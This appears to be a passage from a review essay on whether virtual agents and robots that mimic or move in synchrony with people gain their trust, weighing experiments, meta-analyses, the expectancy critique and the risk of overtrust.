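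The maze experiment is also limited as a test of calibration, because Hale and Hamilton varied the copying and the agents' appearance but not the quality of the advice, and their percentages do not separate good directions from bad ones. Verberne and colleagues also varied whether the agents copied but not how often they were right. The other experiments on copying agents discussed here did not vary reliability either, and in most of them doing so would not have made sense, because the agent was arguing for a policy or making conversation. So there is no direct evidence on whether being copied makes people accept more of an agent's errors. Testing this would be fairly easy, since a program that already controls the copying could also control how often the agent gives wrong directions.

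### Direction, delay and detection

Small details of the copying seem to matter, and some kinds of copying can make people like an agent less. Casasanto and colleagues put 117 Dutch speakers in a virtual supermarket with VIRTUO, an agent that said it wanted to learn about the human world and asked questions about items such as ketchup and light bulbs. For one group, VIRTUO mirrored the participant's head movements after two seconds. For another, it copied them anatomically, turning to its own left when the participant turned left. For a control group, it replayed the previous participant's movements. Casasanto and colleagues then averaged each participant's ratings of how likable, friendly, funny, attractive and intelligent VIRTUO was.

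Anatomical copying lowered the ratings compared with no copying (p = .04). Mirror copying produced higher ratings than anatomical copying (p = .005), but the planned comparison between mirror copying and no copying was not significant (p = .20). Casasanto and colleagues interpret two further analyses (p = .056 and p = .025) as signs of the usual benefit, but they ran these after seeing the data, so the planned test is better evidence.

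The contrast between the two kinds of copying helps with the question of contingency, because in both, VIRTUO's movements depended on the participant's to the same degree and with the same delay. Only turns and tilts differed, since nods look identical either way. If people simply enjoyed getting a response, they should have liked both versions equally. Casasanto and colleagues suggest that mirror copying may be easier to process because people are used to it, or that it may signal readiness to cooperate, since two people who face each other and reach for the same object move as mirror images.

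No participant noticed VIRTUO's copying, but some participants in other experiments did notice being copied. In Hale and Hamilton's Study 1, 11 of 36 people (31%) noticed when the delay was one second, compared with 1 of 26 (4%) at three seconds. In Study 2, 8 of 48 (17%) noticed at three seconds. People seem to like mirror copying best, but *Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008) found that they also notice it more often than copying in the same anatomical direction or on a different axis of rotation.

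A longer delay makes people less likely to notice the copying but may make the agent seem less responsive. Wicher and colleagues cite recordings of natural conversation in which people most commonly copied each other's nods after about 0.6 seconds. They also describe a 2023 experiment by Kroczek and Mühlberger in which participants smiled or frowned at an agent and rated whether its expression was a response to theirs. Ratings peaked at a delay of 0.6 to 0.7 seconds and were lower at shorter and longer delays.

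Aburumman and colleagues (2022) had an agent copy head movements after the natural delay of 0.6 seconds in a picture-description task, and participants rated the copying agent more positively. This suggests that earlier experiments may have missed an effect because their agents copied too slowly. But the agent in the 2022 study also nodded while the participant was speaking, which people commonly do to show they are listening, so some of the benefit could have come from this apparent attentiveness. The results from Study 1 also don't fit a simple explanation based on speed, since the effect on rapport was, if anything, clearer with a three-second delay than with a one-second delay.

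Users noticing the copying would probably be a bigger problem in a workplace than in a laboratory. Participants in these experiments spent minutes with an agent, and researchers usually excluded those who noticed the copying. An officer working with such an agent every day for months would have many more chances to notice, and their reaction would be part of the design's effect.

### Poor virtual humans or false positives?

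Wicher and colleagues count seven published papers on being copied by virtual humans, of which three report positive effects, two mixed effects and two no effect. The positive results appear to be those of Bailenson and Yee, Hasler and colleagues, and Aburumman and colleagues. However, two of the seven papers used physical robots rather than virtual humans. In one of these, participants responded well to a robot that combined mimicry with praise, but showed no clear response to mimicry alone.

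Wicher and colleagues offer two explanations for the mixed record. Virtual humans may still be too unconvincing to produce the effects of a real person's mimicry. Or mimicry alone may have little effect, and many of the positive results from confederate experiments may be false positives.

Chance alone does not easily explain three positive results out of seven. If copying had no effect and each study had five independent measures, about 12% of studies would find a significant benefit on at least one measure, and the probability of three or more such studies out of seven would be about 4%. That probability would be higher if unsuccessful studies went unpublished or if researchers tried several analyses. Both are plausible, since studies of agent mimicry often measure several outcomes and find a benefit on only one. In *Using mimicry of body movements by a virtual agent*, for example, people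 with schizophrenia and a comparison group felt more comfortable with a copying agent on one of three questions about comfort. The other two questions, and one about interacting with the agent again, showed no significant overall effect.

Some evidence supports the idea that virtual humans are not convincing enough. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on eeriness and trust, describes an experiment in which realism raised people's trust in virtual humans in an immersive display but not on a flat screen. Hale and Hamilton used a projector screen, while Bailenson and Yee used a headset. But Casasanto and colleagues also used a headset and found no significant benefit of mirror copying over no copying. Hale and Hamilton's participants gave their agents middling scores for seeming present (medians of 4.45 and 4.75 out of 7), similar to scores in more immersive experiments.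 Accounting for these scores did not reveal an effect of copying.

The most sophisticated agent so far gives little sign that results have improved with the technology, as they should have if poor technology were the main problem. In *Listening and Mirroring*, Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a virtual reality counsellor that used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to hold a spoken conversation. It could copy smiles, lowered brows, head tilts and slouching, usually after two to four seconds. Twenty participants each talked to four versions of the counsellor, which combined copying or no copying with emotionally attentive or neutral wording.

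Copying had no significant effect on perceived empathy, general impressions or eeriness, and its effect on how human the counsellor seemed narrowly missed significance (p = .052). Attentive wording did increase perceived empathy (p = .013). With only 20 participants, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest effect of copying. On the other hand, the comparison favoured copying, because the non-copying counsellor stayed in a neutral idle animation instead of replaying another person's movements. Gomez and colleagues did not measure trust.

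Women whom the counsellor copied for longer did rate it more highly, but this result is exploratory and comes from only eight women. It is also hard to interpret, because the counsellor could copy only the smiles that a participant produced, and someone who was enjoying the conversation would smile more. In the reverse case, Fasya, van den Bos and colleagues (2023), in *Smile mimicry smoothens human-virtual human interactions*, found that participants liked and trusted virtual humans more when they copied the virtual humans' smiles. Here too, the liking could have led to the copying instead of resulting from it.

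On balance, these results are more consistent with a small effect that depends on how the agent copies than with a strong effect or none. The preregistered study found no benefit, and several of the positive results came from one measure among many or from agents that did more than copy. Better virtual humans might make the effect larger, but engineers have little reason to expect that copying a user's head movements will make the user much more likely to follow an agent's advice.

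The poor-technology explanation might still hold in some form if people didn't treat artificial agents as social partners. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies comparing people's responses to an agent and to a human partner who performed equally well. The meta-analysis found no significant difference in how much people relied on the partner under uncertainty, how much they adapted to the partner, or how they rated qualities such as rapport and empathy. Bayesian evidence for equal reliance was strong, but the evidence on whether people reported equal trust was ambiguous.

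People did treat agents differently in other ways. They were less generous to agents, felt less moral obligation towards them, and considered them less likeable and less competent even though agents and humans performed equally well. The gap in liking was not significant when the agent and the human looked alike. These comparisons don't show how people respond to copying, but they make it unlikely that mimicry fails just because people ignore social behaviour from machines. They are also a reason for caution in applying the confederate experiments to software. Many of those experiments measured liking or generosity, where responses to agents and humans differ, and few measured reliance.

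## Walking in step and the dispute over synchrony

Synchrony means moving at the same time as someone else, whether or not the movements are the same. Unlike mimicry, it does not require either person to respond to the other, since both can march to the same drum. Armies still train by marching in step, even though the machine gun made it nearly suicidal in battle. One explanation is that moving together binds a unit. Wiltermuth and Heath's *Synchrony and Cooperation* (2009) reported three experiments that tested whether moving in synchrony makes people cooperate.

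### Three experiments on moving together

In Study 1, an experimenter led 30 people around a university campus in groups of three. Some groups walked in step and the others walked normally. A second experimenter then ran what looked like a separate study, a game played for money over six rounds. In each round, players privately chose a number from 1 to 7. If $c$ is a player's own choice and $m$ is the lowest choice in the group, the payoffs amount to

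$$3.60 + 1.20m - 0.60c$$

dollars. If all three players choose 7, each earns $7.80. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 gets only $0.60, whereas choosing 1 guarantees $4.20. Suppose a player thinks the other two will each pick either 1 or 7. Choosing 7 then beats choosing 1 only if there is a better than even chance that both of them pick 7. The game therefore measures something close to trust, though it is trust in other people's willingness to cooperate and not in their skill.

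People who had walked in step chose 5.4 on average in the first round, compared with 3.6 for the others. Choices in later rounds did not differ significantly. On seven-point scales, those who had walked in step felt more connected to their group (4.5 against 2.9) and said they had trusted it more (5.6 against 4.1). They were no happier (4.7 against 4.8), which counts against an older theory that marching and dancing bond people through shared joy.

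In Study 2, 96 people, again in groups of three, listened to "O Canada" through headphones. Some groups sang in time, and others sang and moved plastic cups from side to side in time. In an asynchronous condition, each person heard the anthem at a different tempo, so the group sang and moved out of time. In a control condition, people held a cup still and read the lyrics silently. Wiltermuth and Heath told every group that its pay depended on how well it did together, to test whether synchrony had an effect beyond that of a shared goal.

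In the same number game, the synchronous groups chose higher numbers than the asynchronous groups in the first and last rounds. They did not choose significantly higher numbers than the silent control groups in either round (p of about .10 and .12), although they earned more overall. Moving the cups while singing had no added effect, and happiness again did not differ between groups.

Study 3 repeated the singing and cups with 105 people but changed the game so that cooperating cost players money. Players had ten tokens in each of five rounds. A token was worth 50 cents to a player who kept it, while a token given to the group paid 25 cents to each of the three members, so giving one away cost the giver 25 cents. Contributions usually fall over the rounds of such games. They fell in the asynchronous groups but not in the synchronous groups, which gave significantly more in every round after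 the first.

The evidence on cooperation is fairly consistent across the three experiments, but thinner on trust. Only Study 1 found a clear difference in trust. Participants in Study 2 answered the same question, but Wiltermuth and Heath do not report the result. In Study 3, trust ratings averaged 4.6 in the synchronous groups and 4.0 in the asynchronous groups, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p of about .08).

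The clear result in Study 1 also has weaknesses. Participants rated their trust after the game, so people whose partners had just chosen high numbers may have remembered trusting them more. The 30 participants walked in only ten groups, and people who share a walk and a game are likely to give similar ratings. The analysis of trust treated all 30 as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

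None of the three experiments measured how capable participants thought their partners were. Synchrony may be evidence of competence in one narrow case, when a task requires physical coordination. In an experiment by Valdesolo and colleagues, moving in synchrony made people more sensitive to each other's movements, which helped them on a later task of this kind.

### What the meta-analyses found

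*Prosocial Consequences of Interpersonal Synchrony* (Rennung and Göritz, 2016) combined 60 similar experiments, published and unpublished, with a median of 48 participants each. The average effect was 0.48 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 0.56. At that size, the average person in a synchronous group scores higher than about 68% of people in a control group. Effects were similar for attitudes such as closeness, liking and trust (0.49) and for behaviour such as cooperating and helping (0.45).

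Mogan, Fischer and Bulbulia (2017) analysed 42 studies with 4,327 participants and reached similar conclusions. They report a medium-sized effect on prosocial behaviour (behaviour that benefits others) and a small-to-medium effect on how bonded people felt. The two meta-analyses presumably share many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Rennung and Göritz also found signs that unpublished failures had inflated the effect on behaviour, and a standard correction reduced it from 0.45 to 0.31. They could not show that synchrony worked better than other interactive activities, such as talking or solving a puzzle together, although only four experiments had compared them directly. Their category of attitudes combines trust with liking, similarity and feelings of unity, so it gives no separate estimate for trust.

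### The expectancy critique

The usual explanation for these effects is that synchrony blurs the boundary between self and other. People recognise their own actions partly because what they feel and see matches what they were about to do. When a partner moves at the same moment, the partner's movement matches too, and on this account people start to favour the partner somewhat as they favour themselves.

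Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022), in *Expectancy Effects Threaten the Inferential Validity of Synchrony-Prosociality Research*, suspect that much of the effect comes instead from experimenters and participants expecting synchrony to bring people together. They cite an older review of 345 studies in eight areas of research, which found that experimenters' expectations had an average effect of 0.70 standard deviations, larger than the average effect of synchrony.

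Their argument begins with blinding. They estimate, from Rennung and Göritz's coding, that in about 75% of the experiments the experimenters knew which condition participants were in. This overstates what the coding shows, because it counts unclear cases as unblinded. Of the 60 experiments, 33 did not have blind experimenters and 12 gave too little information to tell. Even so, only 15 clearly had blind experimenters, and none of the three by Wiltermuth and Heath did.

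Blinding appears to matter a great deal. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, with the number of experiments in brackets.

| Experimenter | Attitudes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Not blind | 0.60 (27) | 0.63 (17) |
| Unclear | 0.29 (10) | 0.44 (9) |
| Blind | 0.31 (11) | 0.07 (9) |

With blind experimenters, the effect on behaviour was indistinguishable from zero, but its confidence interval (−0.19 to 0.33) does not rule out a modest benefit.

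Experiments with blind experimenters might differ from the rest in other ways. For instance, in seven of the nine that measured behaviour, participants fell into synchrony incidentally, by following a beat or a recording. Incidental synchrony had a smaller effect on behaviour than deliberate synchrony (0.31 against 0.64). But after Rennung and Göritz adjusted for this difference, effects were still 0.52 larger where experimenters were not blind.

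Three of the nine experiments come from Schachner and Mehr, two of the critics. Leaving those three out would raise the average only slightly, to between 0.1 and 0.15, so the result does not depend on the critics' own data.

Atwood and colleagues then point to failed replications. Schachner and Garvin (2010) twice repeated the singing-and-cups procedure from Study 3 with blind experimenters. Synchrony did not increase cooperation, conformity, trust, feelings of similarity or the sense of being on the same team. However, they did not repeat the walk from Study 1, and they presented the work as a conference poster, which offers less detail to check than a journal article. The data may overlap with the experiments by Schachner and Mehr in the meta-analysis, two of which tested cooperation and conformity with only 27 and 55 people. If so, the failed replications are partly the same evidence as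 the near-zero average, and they were small enough to miss a real effect.

Other null results come from researchers outside this dispute. Kirschner and Ilari found that drumming together did not make Brazilian and German preschool children more helpful. *Social Bonds and Exercise* (2015) reports an experiment with rowers in which moderate exercise led to more cooperation in an economic game than light exercise did, but synchrony made no difference.

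### What 216 people predicted

The critique ends with a preregistered survey in which Atwood and colleagues had 216 people read a short description of the walk in Study 1 and predict how the walkers would feel. Respondents predicted that people who walked in step would feel more connected, more trusting and more like a team. They also predicted greater similarity, though that difference did not survive correction for multiple comparisons. They did not expect the walkers to be any happier.

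The predictions therefore match what people reported after actually walking, including the lack of any effect on happiness. The predicted and reported effects also did not differ significantly in size, but only 30 people did the real walk, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

The survey shows that people hold expectations specific enough to produce the attitudes in Study 1, but not that those expectations did produce them. People would make the same predictions if walking in step really did bring people closer and they had noticed this in their own lives. Similarly, most people could predict that a long walk is tiring, but nobody would conclude that the tiredness is a placebo effect. Atwood and colleagues accept that neither the survey nor the earlier literature shows that synchrony has no effect.

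The survey also covered only attitudes, and the details of Study 1 suggest that participants' expectations explain its trust ratings better than its first-round choices. When participants chose their first number, they believed the walk belonged to a different study, so they had little reason to match their choice to a theory about walking. But they rated their trust just after being asked how connected they had felt during the walk, which made the link obvious. The experimenter who led the walk could still have influenced the choices, perhaps by being friendlier to the groups walking in step.

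Blinding the experimenter does not control for participants' expectations, since people who walk in step know they are doing so. The effect of 0.31 on attitudes that remains with blinded experimenters could still come partly from those expectations.

### The reply

Tunçgenç, Bamford and colleagues (2023), in *The Synchrony-Prosociality Link Cannot Be Explained Away as Expectancy Effect*, respond by citing studies in which they think experimenters could not have influenced the result. In one by Cirelli and colleagues, 14-month-old infants were more helpful after bouncing in synchrony with someone, even though different experimenters ran the bouncing and the helping test. Separating these roles protects the helping test from influence, but the person bouncing with the infant still knew whether they were in time. Experiments that use puppets to create the synchrony avoid this problem because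 a puppet's face cannot give the infant a hint.

They also cite a double-blind virtual reality experiment by Tarr and colleagues (2018), in which participants moved alongside avatars that were either in time with them or out of time. People reported feeling closer to avatars that moved in time. Atwood and colleagues call the results mixed, since the predicted effects appeared on only two of six measures and most participants did not believe that their virtual partners were real people. Tunçgenç and colleagues respond that closeness was the main measure and that several of the others were new and possibly unreliable. Giving priority to a well-established main measure is reasonable. But double-blinding could not hide from participants whether the avatars were moving in time with them, so their expectations could still have affected how close they said they felt.

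Developmental evidence handles that problem better, because infants are very unlikely to guess what a researcher hopes to find. At 12 months they tend to prefer partners who move in time with them, and at 15 months they expect people who move in synchrony to be socially closer. In each case, infants three months younger did not show the pattern. Tunçgenç and colleagues infer that children learn the association from everyday life, in which caregivers constantly match their timing to the baby's. On this view, adults expect synchrony to bring people together because they have learned from experience that it does.

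The last step is less secure than the evidence for it. Rennung and Göritz note that people also fall into synchrony more readily with relatives and with people they want to get to know. A child could therefore correctly learn that closeness and synchrony go together even if closeness mostly caused synchrony rather than the reverse.

Tunçgenç and colleagues also criticise the survey. They argue that imagining an action can have effects similar to performing it, and that the respondents were students who may have recognised a typical psychology experiment. The survey had no cover story and did not check whether respondents had guessed its purpose. The objection about imagination is not strong, because Atwood and colleagues anticipated it by keeping the description brief and asking about other people's feelings. The objection about students is fair, but synchrony experiments often use students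 too, and students who recognised the set-up in the survey might also recognise it in the laboratory.

The reply makes it likely that synchrony has some effect on how close people feel, but it gives much weaker support for an effect on how adults behave. Tunçgenç and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural effect disappeared in experiments that controlled for experimenter bias, and the behavioural counterexample they describe involves infants. A cautious estimate for adults is a benefit of up to about 0.3 standard deviations in reported attitudes and an uncertain, probably smaller, benefit in behaviour.

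### Newer experiments

More recent work has used technology to reduce the experimenter's role. In two experiments in *GrooVR*, people drummed with avatars in virtual reality, either in time or out of time. Those who drummed in time reported liking the avatar more in both experiments, the second of which used an avatar depicting a Middle Eastern refugee. In the first experiment, though, synchrony did not affect how people behaved in an economic game. Older experiments with blind experimenters found the same split between attitudes and behaviour.

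In *The Moving Mandala*, Cross, Pares and colleagues (2025) had sixty children aged eight and nine play in groups of four on a large floor projection, which guided their movements without an adult leading them. Each child then privately chose how to divide sweets with the other three. Children who had moved in synchrony without rhythmic music chose an equal split more often, and favoured themselves less often, than children who had moved out of time.

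The result suggests that experimenters' behaviour doesn't explain everything, but it is fragile. Sixty children in groups of four make only 15 groups, or five per condition, and the analysis treated the children as independent. Children who moved in synchrony to rhythmic music shared less fairly than those who did so without it, which no simple theory of synchrony predicts. Cross and colleagues write in their abstract that the musical version produced more sharing, which contradicts their results. A second game, meant to measure how close the children wanted to be to each other, did not go as planned, and they added a new analysis of it during testing.

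Neither study separates the effect of synchrony from the effect of what participants believe about it. Atwood and colleagues suggest manipulating the belief. Researchers could assign people to move in or out of time and, independently, give them evidence that synchrony does or does not bring people together. If synchrony acts directly, it should help both belief groups. If the benefit comes entirely from expectation, it should shrink or vanish among people who expect none, and might reverse among people led to believe that synchrony pushes people apart.

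### What follows for machines

The kind of expectation involved matters to someone designing a robot or a virtual agent. If participants just gave the answers they thought researchers wanted, the effect should disappear outside the laboratory. But an expectation can also change how people really feel, as placebos can with pain. In that case, a machine that moved in time with its user might still gain some trust, provided the user believed that moving together creates a bond and that this applies to machines. The 216 people in the survey made predictions about human walkers, so their answers don't show whether people expect the same of a robot.

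Synchrony with a robot might not have the effects it has between people. Michael, McEllin and Felber point out in *Prosocial effects of coordination* that when two people keep time only because both follow an outside cue, neither can infer much about the other's attitude or willingness to adapt. *Beyond unison*, a review of joint music-making, uses similar reasoning to explain why deliberate synchrony affects behaviour more than incidental synchrony does. A user who knows that a program keeps a robot in time with everyone has no reason to think the robot is well disposed towards them in particular. But if synchrony works by blurring self and other, this knowledge should make little difference. The experiment by Tarr and colleagues offers some support for this, since people felt closer to avatars that moved in time with them even though most did not believe a real person controlled them.

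Researchers could test this by keeping a robot's timing identical for everyone and varying only the explanation. They would tell some users that the robot adapts to them and others that it follows a fixed clock. If the first group trusted the robot more, a manufacturer could change how much people trusted it just by describing its timing differently, and an accurate briefing could remove any trust that rested on a mistaken belief.

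## Robots and computer partners that move in time with people

Using a machine instead of a human partner can keep the partner's manner constant, but it does not isolate the effect of timing. A partner that moves in time with someone may also be easier to predict, more responsive or better at the task, and most of these experiments varied more than one of those qualities at once.

### Computers that stand in for a person

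In *Synchronization can influence trust following virtual interaction* (Launay, Dean and Bailes, 2013), people moved to sounds that seemed to come from another person, but a computer algorithm generated the sounds. People who felt more in time with the sounds scored higher on a measure of trust, but success at the task predicted trust about as well. An objective measure of synchrony was related to trust only when people were told to move at the same time as the sounds, and being in time presumably counts as success under those instructions. Participants may therefore have trusted the supposed partner because the task had gone well.

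A follow-up, *Synchronising movements with the sounds of a virtual partner enhances partner likeability*, compared moving at the same time as a partner's sounds with moving in the gaps between them. People liked the partner more after moving with the sounds. The comparison is useful because participants have to anticipate the sounds in both cases, which should make the partner about equally predictable. But moving off the beat is usually harder, so success at the timing task could again explain some of the difference.

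Fujiwara, Hoegen and colleagues (2022), in *Synchrony facilitates altruistic decision making for non-human avatars*, studied concessions in bargaining. Each of 172 people spent up to ten minutes negotiating with an on-screen character called Sam over how to divide items such as chairs and an antique clock. Two hidden experimenters controlled Sam's speech and gestures and tried to win. In some negotiations the two sides valued the items differently, so both could do well, and in others their interests conflicted.

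Fujiwara and colleagues measured synchrony with Sam afterwards from video, without having told participants to move in time with him. People whose movements matched Sam's more closely had a better impression of him (a correlation of 0.35). In the win-win negotiations, they also scored lower and Sam scored higher. Where interests conflicted, synchrony made no difference to the outcome.

If synchrony caused those concessions, people were giving more to an opponent who was trying to beat them. But getting on well with Sam may lead people both to move with him and to concede more. The measure also adds up mismatches over the whole negotiation, so a negotiation that is short or has little movement tends to count as more synchronous. Fujiwara and colleagues found that their main results held after they adjusted for length, but that adjustment doesn't account for differences in how much people moved.

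The drumming experiments in *GrooVR* assigned people to drum in or out of time with a software-controlled partner, and told them that it was not a real person. People chose between a guaranteed £4.50 and an unknown sum that the partner had supposedly set aside for them, and taking the unknown sum counted as trust. In the first experiment, 25 of the 40 people who drummed in time took the unknown sum, compared with 22 of the 40 who drummed out of time (p = .50). In the second, which presented the partner as a refugee, the figures were 31 of 39 and 22 of 39 (p = .03). When the two are pooled, 71% of people who drummed in time took the unknown sum, compared with 56% of those who drummed out of time, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Synchrony did not affect how much money people gave the partner in either experiment.

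The out-of-time partner also drummed badly. On any given beat, it had an 80% chance of staying silent or hitting the wrong drum, and it often played late. The in-time partner's error rate was 5%. Participants who trusted the out-of-time partner less were therefore responding partly to its incompetence.

### Robots that move with the user

Researchers at Bangor University ran a better-controlled comparison in 2018 with Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. Participants used a pen to follow a dot around a circle on a tablet while Pepper, sitting beside them, made circles in the air. Pepper moved either at the same speed as the dot or about 2.5 times as fast, and a room divider kept the experimenter from seeing which speed it used. Participants then rated how likeable, humanlike and intelligent Pepper seemed, and could stay on without extra pay to ask it questions.

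Synchrony had no significant effect on the ratings (p = .42) or on the number of questions (p = .67). This is weak evidence of no effect, because the final analysis covered only 45 of the 71 people recruited. With that sample, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, nearly three times the benefit that seems plausible for synchrony between people. Both groups also rated Pepper as very likeable, which left little room for synchrony to raise the ratings. Ten people in the out-of-time group believed Pepper had moved in time with them, but regrouping participants by what they believed did not change the result.

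The Bangor researchers had expected a benefit partly because of an online video survey by Lehmann and colleagues (2015), *In Good Company?*, in which people responded well to a robot whose movements followed a person's actions. But "synchrony" there meant that the robot turned its "gaze" towards whatever the person was doing, such as putting a flower in a vase, and in the opposite condition it turned away. Viewers were therefore comparing an attentive robot with one that seemed to ignore its user, whereas Pepper followed the task and ignored the participant in both conditions.

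*In Sync* (Bartkowski, Nowak and colleagues, 2023) used a robot that looked nothing like a person, a flexible one-metre rod on a stand. Fifty-one people, in three groups of 17, each spent three minutes alone with it while wearing a motion sensor on their back. For one group, the rod bent as they bent, but after a slight delay, which is closer to mimicry than to strict synchrony. For another group it swayed regularly from side to side, and for the third it moved at random. Participants then completed a 12-item questionnaire on trust in automation. After that, they could give the robot any number of the five coins they had earned, worth about $3 in all, and the robot could keep the money or return up to three times as much.

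| Measure | Followed the user | Swayed regularly | Moved at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust, mean (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| "The system is reliable", median | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| "The system is dependable", median | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| "I am familiar with the system", median | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Coins staked, mean (0 to 5) | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

People trusted the robot that followed them significantly more than either of the others. But the questionnaire counts familiarity as part of trust, and familiarity ratings changed by far the most. If the average familiarity rating rose as much as the median, familiarity alone accounts for a third to a half of the difference in overall trust. Reliability ratings did not differ significantly.

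The instructions also favoured the robot that followed people. Bartkowski and colleagues asked participants to check how the robot reacted to their movements, but in two of the three groups it did not react at all. Those participants could reasonably have concluded that it was broken. The investigator who handed out the questionnaire could also read the condition number on the device, so the expectancy critique of synchrony research applies here too.

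The number of coins staked did not differ significantly between groups or correlate with the trust ratings. The coin game was a poor test of trust because participants treated it as gambling, the investigator stayed in the room, and groups of 17 were too small to reliably reveal a difference of less than about one and a half coins. Still, the experiment gives no sign that higher trust ratings led people to risk more.

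### Timing, predictability and competence

When a rescue worker and a robot carry a stretcher together, they are less likely to drop the patient if the robot keeps in step and slows when the worker expects it to. Good timing is part of doing this job well, so it gives the worker a real reason to rely on the robot for that job. The same robot might also recommend which building to search next, but its ability to walk in step is not evidence that the recommendation is good. If the worker trusted the recommendation because the robot carried the stretcher well, that trust would lack what Lee and See call specificity.

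This makes synchrony harder to study than praise. Putting a partner out of time may also make it less predictable, responsive or skilled, and people have good reasons to mind all three.

Predictability alone doesn't explain the results with robots. The regularly swaying rod was easy to predict, yet people trusted it about as little as the one that moved at random. Pepper's circles were regular at both speeds, and people liked it equally at both. Clear benefits appeared when the better-liked machine was also more responsive, like the rod that followed its user, or more skilled, like the drummer. So people may care more about whether a machine responds to them or does its job well than about whether it shares their timing. But the Pepper experiment is too small to support much of this argument, and the comparison between moving on and off a partner's sounds suggests that shared timing matters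 somewhat.

Some evidence suggests that people treat synchrony as a sign of ability. In *Synchronous motion predicts enhanced perceived human–robot teamwork*, Correia and Marques-Quinteiro (2025) showed 34 people videos of a person and a robot moving their heads in time and out of time. Viewers expected the pair moving in time to work better as a team on a collaborative task, but their wish to join the pair did not differ significantly between videos (p = .06). If synchrony worked by making people like the robot, it should have affected that wish at least as much. Everyone saw both videos, so the contrast was hard to miss, and viewers rated the pair, not the robot alone. Still, matching head movements is very weak evidence of skill at a task, so the result hints that people infer ability from synchrony in a way that would cause overtrust.

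A better experiment would have people do a physical task with a robot that moves either exactly in time with them or always late by the same amount. The late robot would be just as predictable. The robot would then give advice on an unrelated question, at an error rate the researchers set. If people who had moved in time with it accepted more of its wrong advice, shared timing would have distorted their trust.

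### A search team with two rovers

*Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues, 2024) describes a University of Bristol experiment that is closer to real teamwork. In December 2023, 22 members of the public searched a space of about 200 square metres for damage to imaginary gas pipes. Each worked with two small four-wheeled rovers, marked red and blue. The rovers seemed to drive themselves, but two experimenters controlled them remotely. Participants used a tablet to scan codes at waist height. When a code indicated damage, the participant had to call a rover to inspect a second code near the floor.

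For half of the participants, the rovers stopped responding to calls between the third and sixth minutes. Afterwards, these participants gave the robots an average trust score of 60.5%, compared with 81.1% among those whose rovers kept working (p < .01). The first group's average had been 73.3% before the task, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = .22).

Ultrasound beacons on the rovers and the participant's hard hat tracked their positions. Whenever a rover was within two metres of the participant, Webb and colleagues compared the pair's movement speeds over time using cross-approximate entropy. This measures how irregular one series is relative to patterns in the other, so a lower value means more closely matched movement. They then tested whether people whose movements became less closely matched with the rovers' after the interruption also lost more trust.

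They did for the blue rover (a correlation of −0.65, p = .04). For the red rover, the correlation was −0.42 and not significant. Among participants whose rovers had kept working, both correlations were positive and not significant. Each correlation is based on only ten people, because the tracking system lost one person's data from each group. The 95% confidence interval for the blue rover runs from about −0.91 to −0.03, and one result at p = .04 among four correlations is not strong evidence.

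Even if the link is real, its cause is unclear. Webb and colleagues suggest that moving together may build trust and that losing trust may make people move less fluently with a robot. They also point out that people might struggle to find the rhythm again after three minutes without working together. The rovers' top speed was 0.4 metres per second, well below walking pace, so anyone who gave up waiting and walked on would also look out of step. The experimenters driving the rovers may have adjusted to some participants better than to others. Participants rated their trust only before and after the whole task, so the data can't show whether trust or movement changed first.

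The two rovers were practically identical, but a demonstration before the task had led most people to start searching anticlockwise, the same way as the blue one. They stayed closer to it and tended to do more joint inspections with it. In the interviews, one participant said they found the blue rover more dependable at first because it was following them and working as part of the team. The blue rover thus seems to have gained unearned trust because it happened to search in the same direction as most people. But people also found it especially frustrating when a rover right beside them refused to help.

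### Lever or sensor

A designer could make a robot move in time with people so that they trust it more, or could measure how closely a person moves with the robot to estimate how much that person trusts it.

Randomised experiments provide some evidence that synchrony can change how people respond to a machine, but mainly in what they say about it. Synchrony raised ratings of the rod and the virtual drummer, though in both cases the comparison machine was less responsive or less skilled. It mostly did not change behaviour, and none of the experiments tested whether people accepted more bad advice.

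The case for a sensor rests on correlations. Besides the Bristol experiment, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, studied people working with a robot arm that helped them mix chemicals. The arm varied its speed and how close it came to the person's body and head, and people repeatedly chose which of two movements better promoted their trust. A machine-learning model predicted these choices with 84% accuracy. One of its inputs was how well the speeds of hand and robot matched:

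$$\sigma = 1 - |h - r|,$$

where $h$ and $r$ are the speeds of the hand and the robot, each rescaled to run from 0 (its slowest) to 1 (its fastest). If the hand is at 0.6 and the robot at 0.45, $\sigma$ is 0.85.

The 84% figure is for a combination of signals, including reaction time, where people looked and how smoothly the robot moved. Some of these describe the robot rather than the person, so the model may partly have learned which movements people tend to prefer. The labels also recorded which movements people preferred, not how much they trusted the robot.

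Closer coordination doesn't always indicate a better opinion of the machine. In *Synchrony, Affect, and Perceived Autonomy in Virtual Robot-Facilitated Anxiety Support Groups*, Dust, Soleymani and colleagues (2026) measured how closely people matched each other's head movements in support groups led by a virtual robot. Participants with more negative attitudes towards robots showed greater synchrony with one another, not with the robot. Fujiwara and colleagues describe earlier work in which people adapted their wording most to a computer they had heard was bad at conversation. According to *Resonance as a Design Strategy for AI and Social Robots*, competition can even reverse the matching of facial expressions, as when a winner smiles at a loser's frown.

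On this evidence, synchrony might serve as one noisy signal of trust among several, calibrated for each task. This is more defensible than using synchrony to raise trust, since measuring trust need not inflate it. The two uses also conflict, because a robot that continually matches its speed to the user's hand will push $\sigma$ towards 1 whatever the user thinks of the robot, and $\sigma$ then no longer indicates trust.

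Sensor readings also can't show whether trust is too high or too low unless the system compares them with the robot's actual reliability. Webb and colleagues hope that a fall in co-movement could give early warning that trust needs repair. In their experiment, though, the rovers had failed for three minutes, so some loss of trust was reasonable. Restoring that trust with friendlier movement, without fixing the communications, would have produced overtrust.

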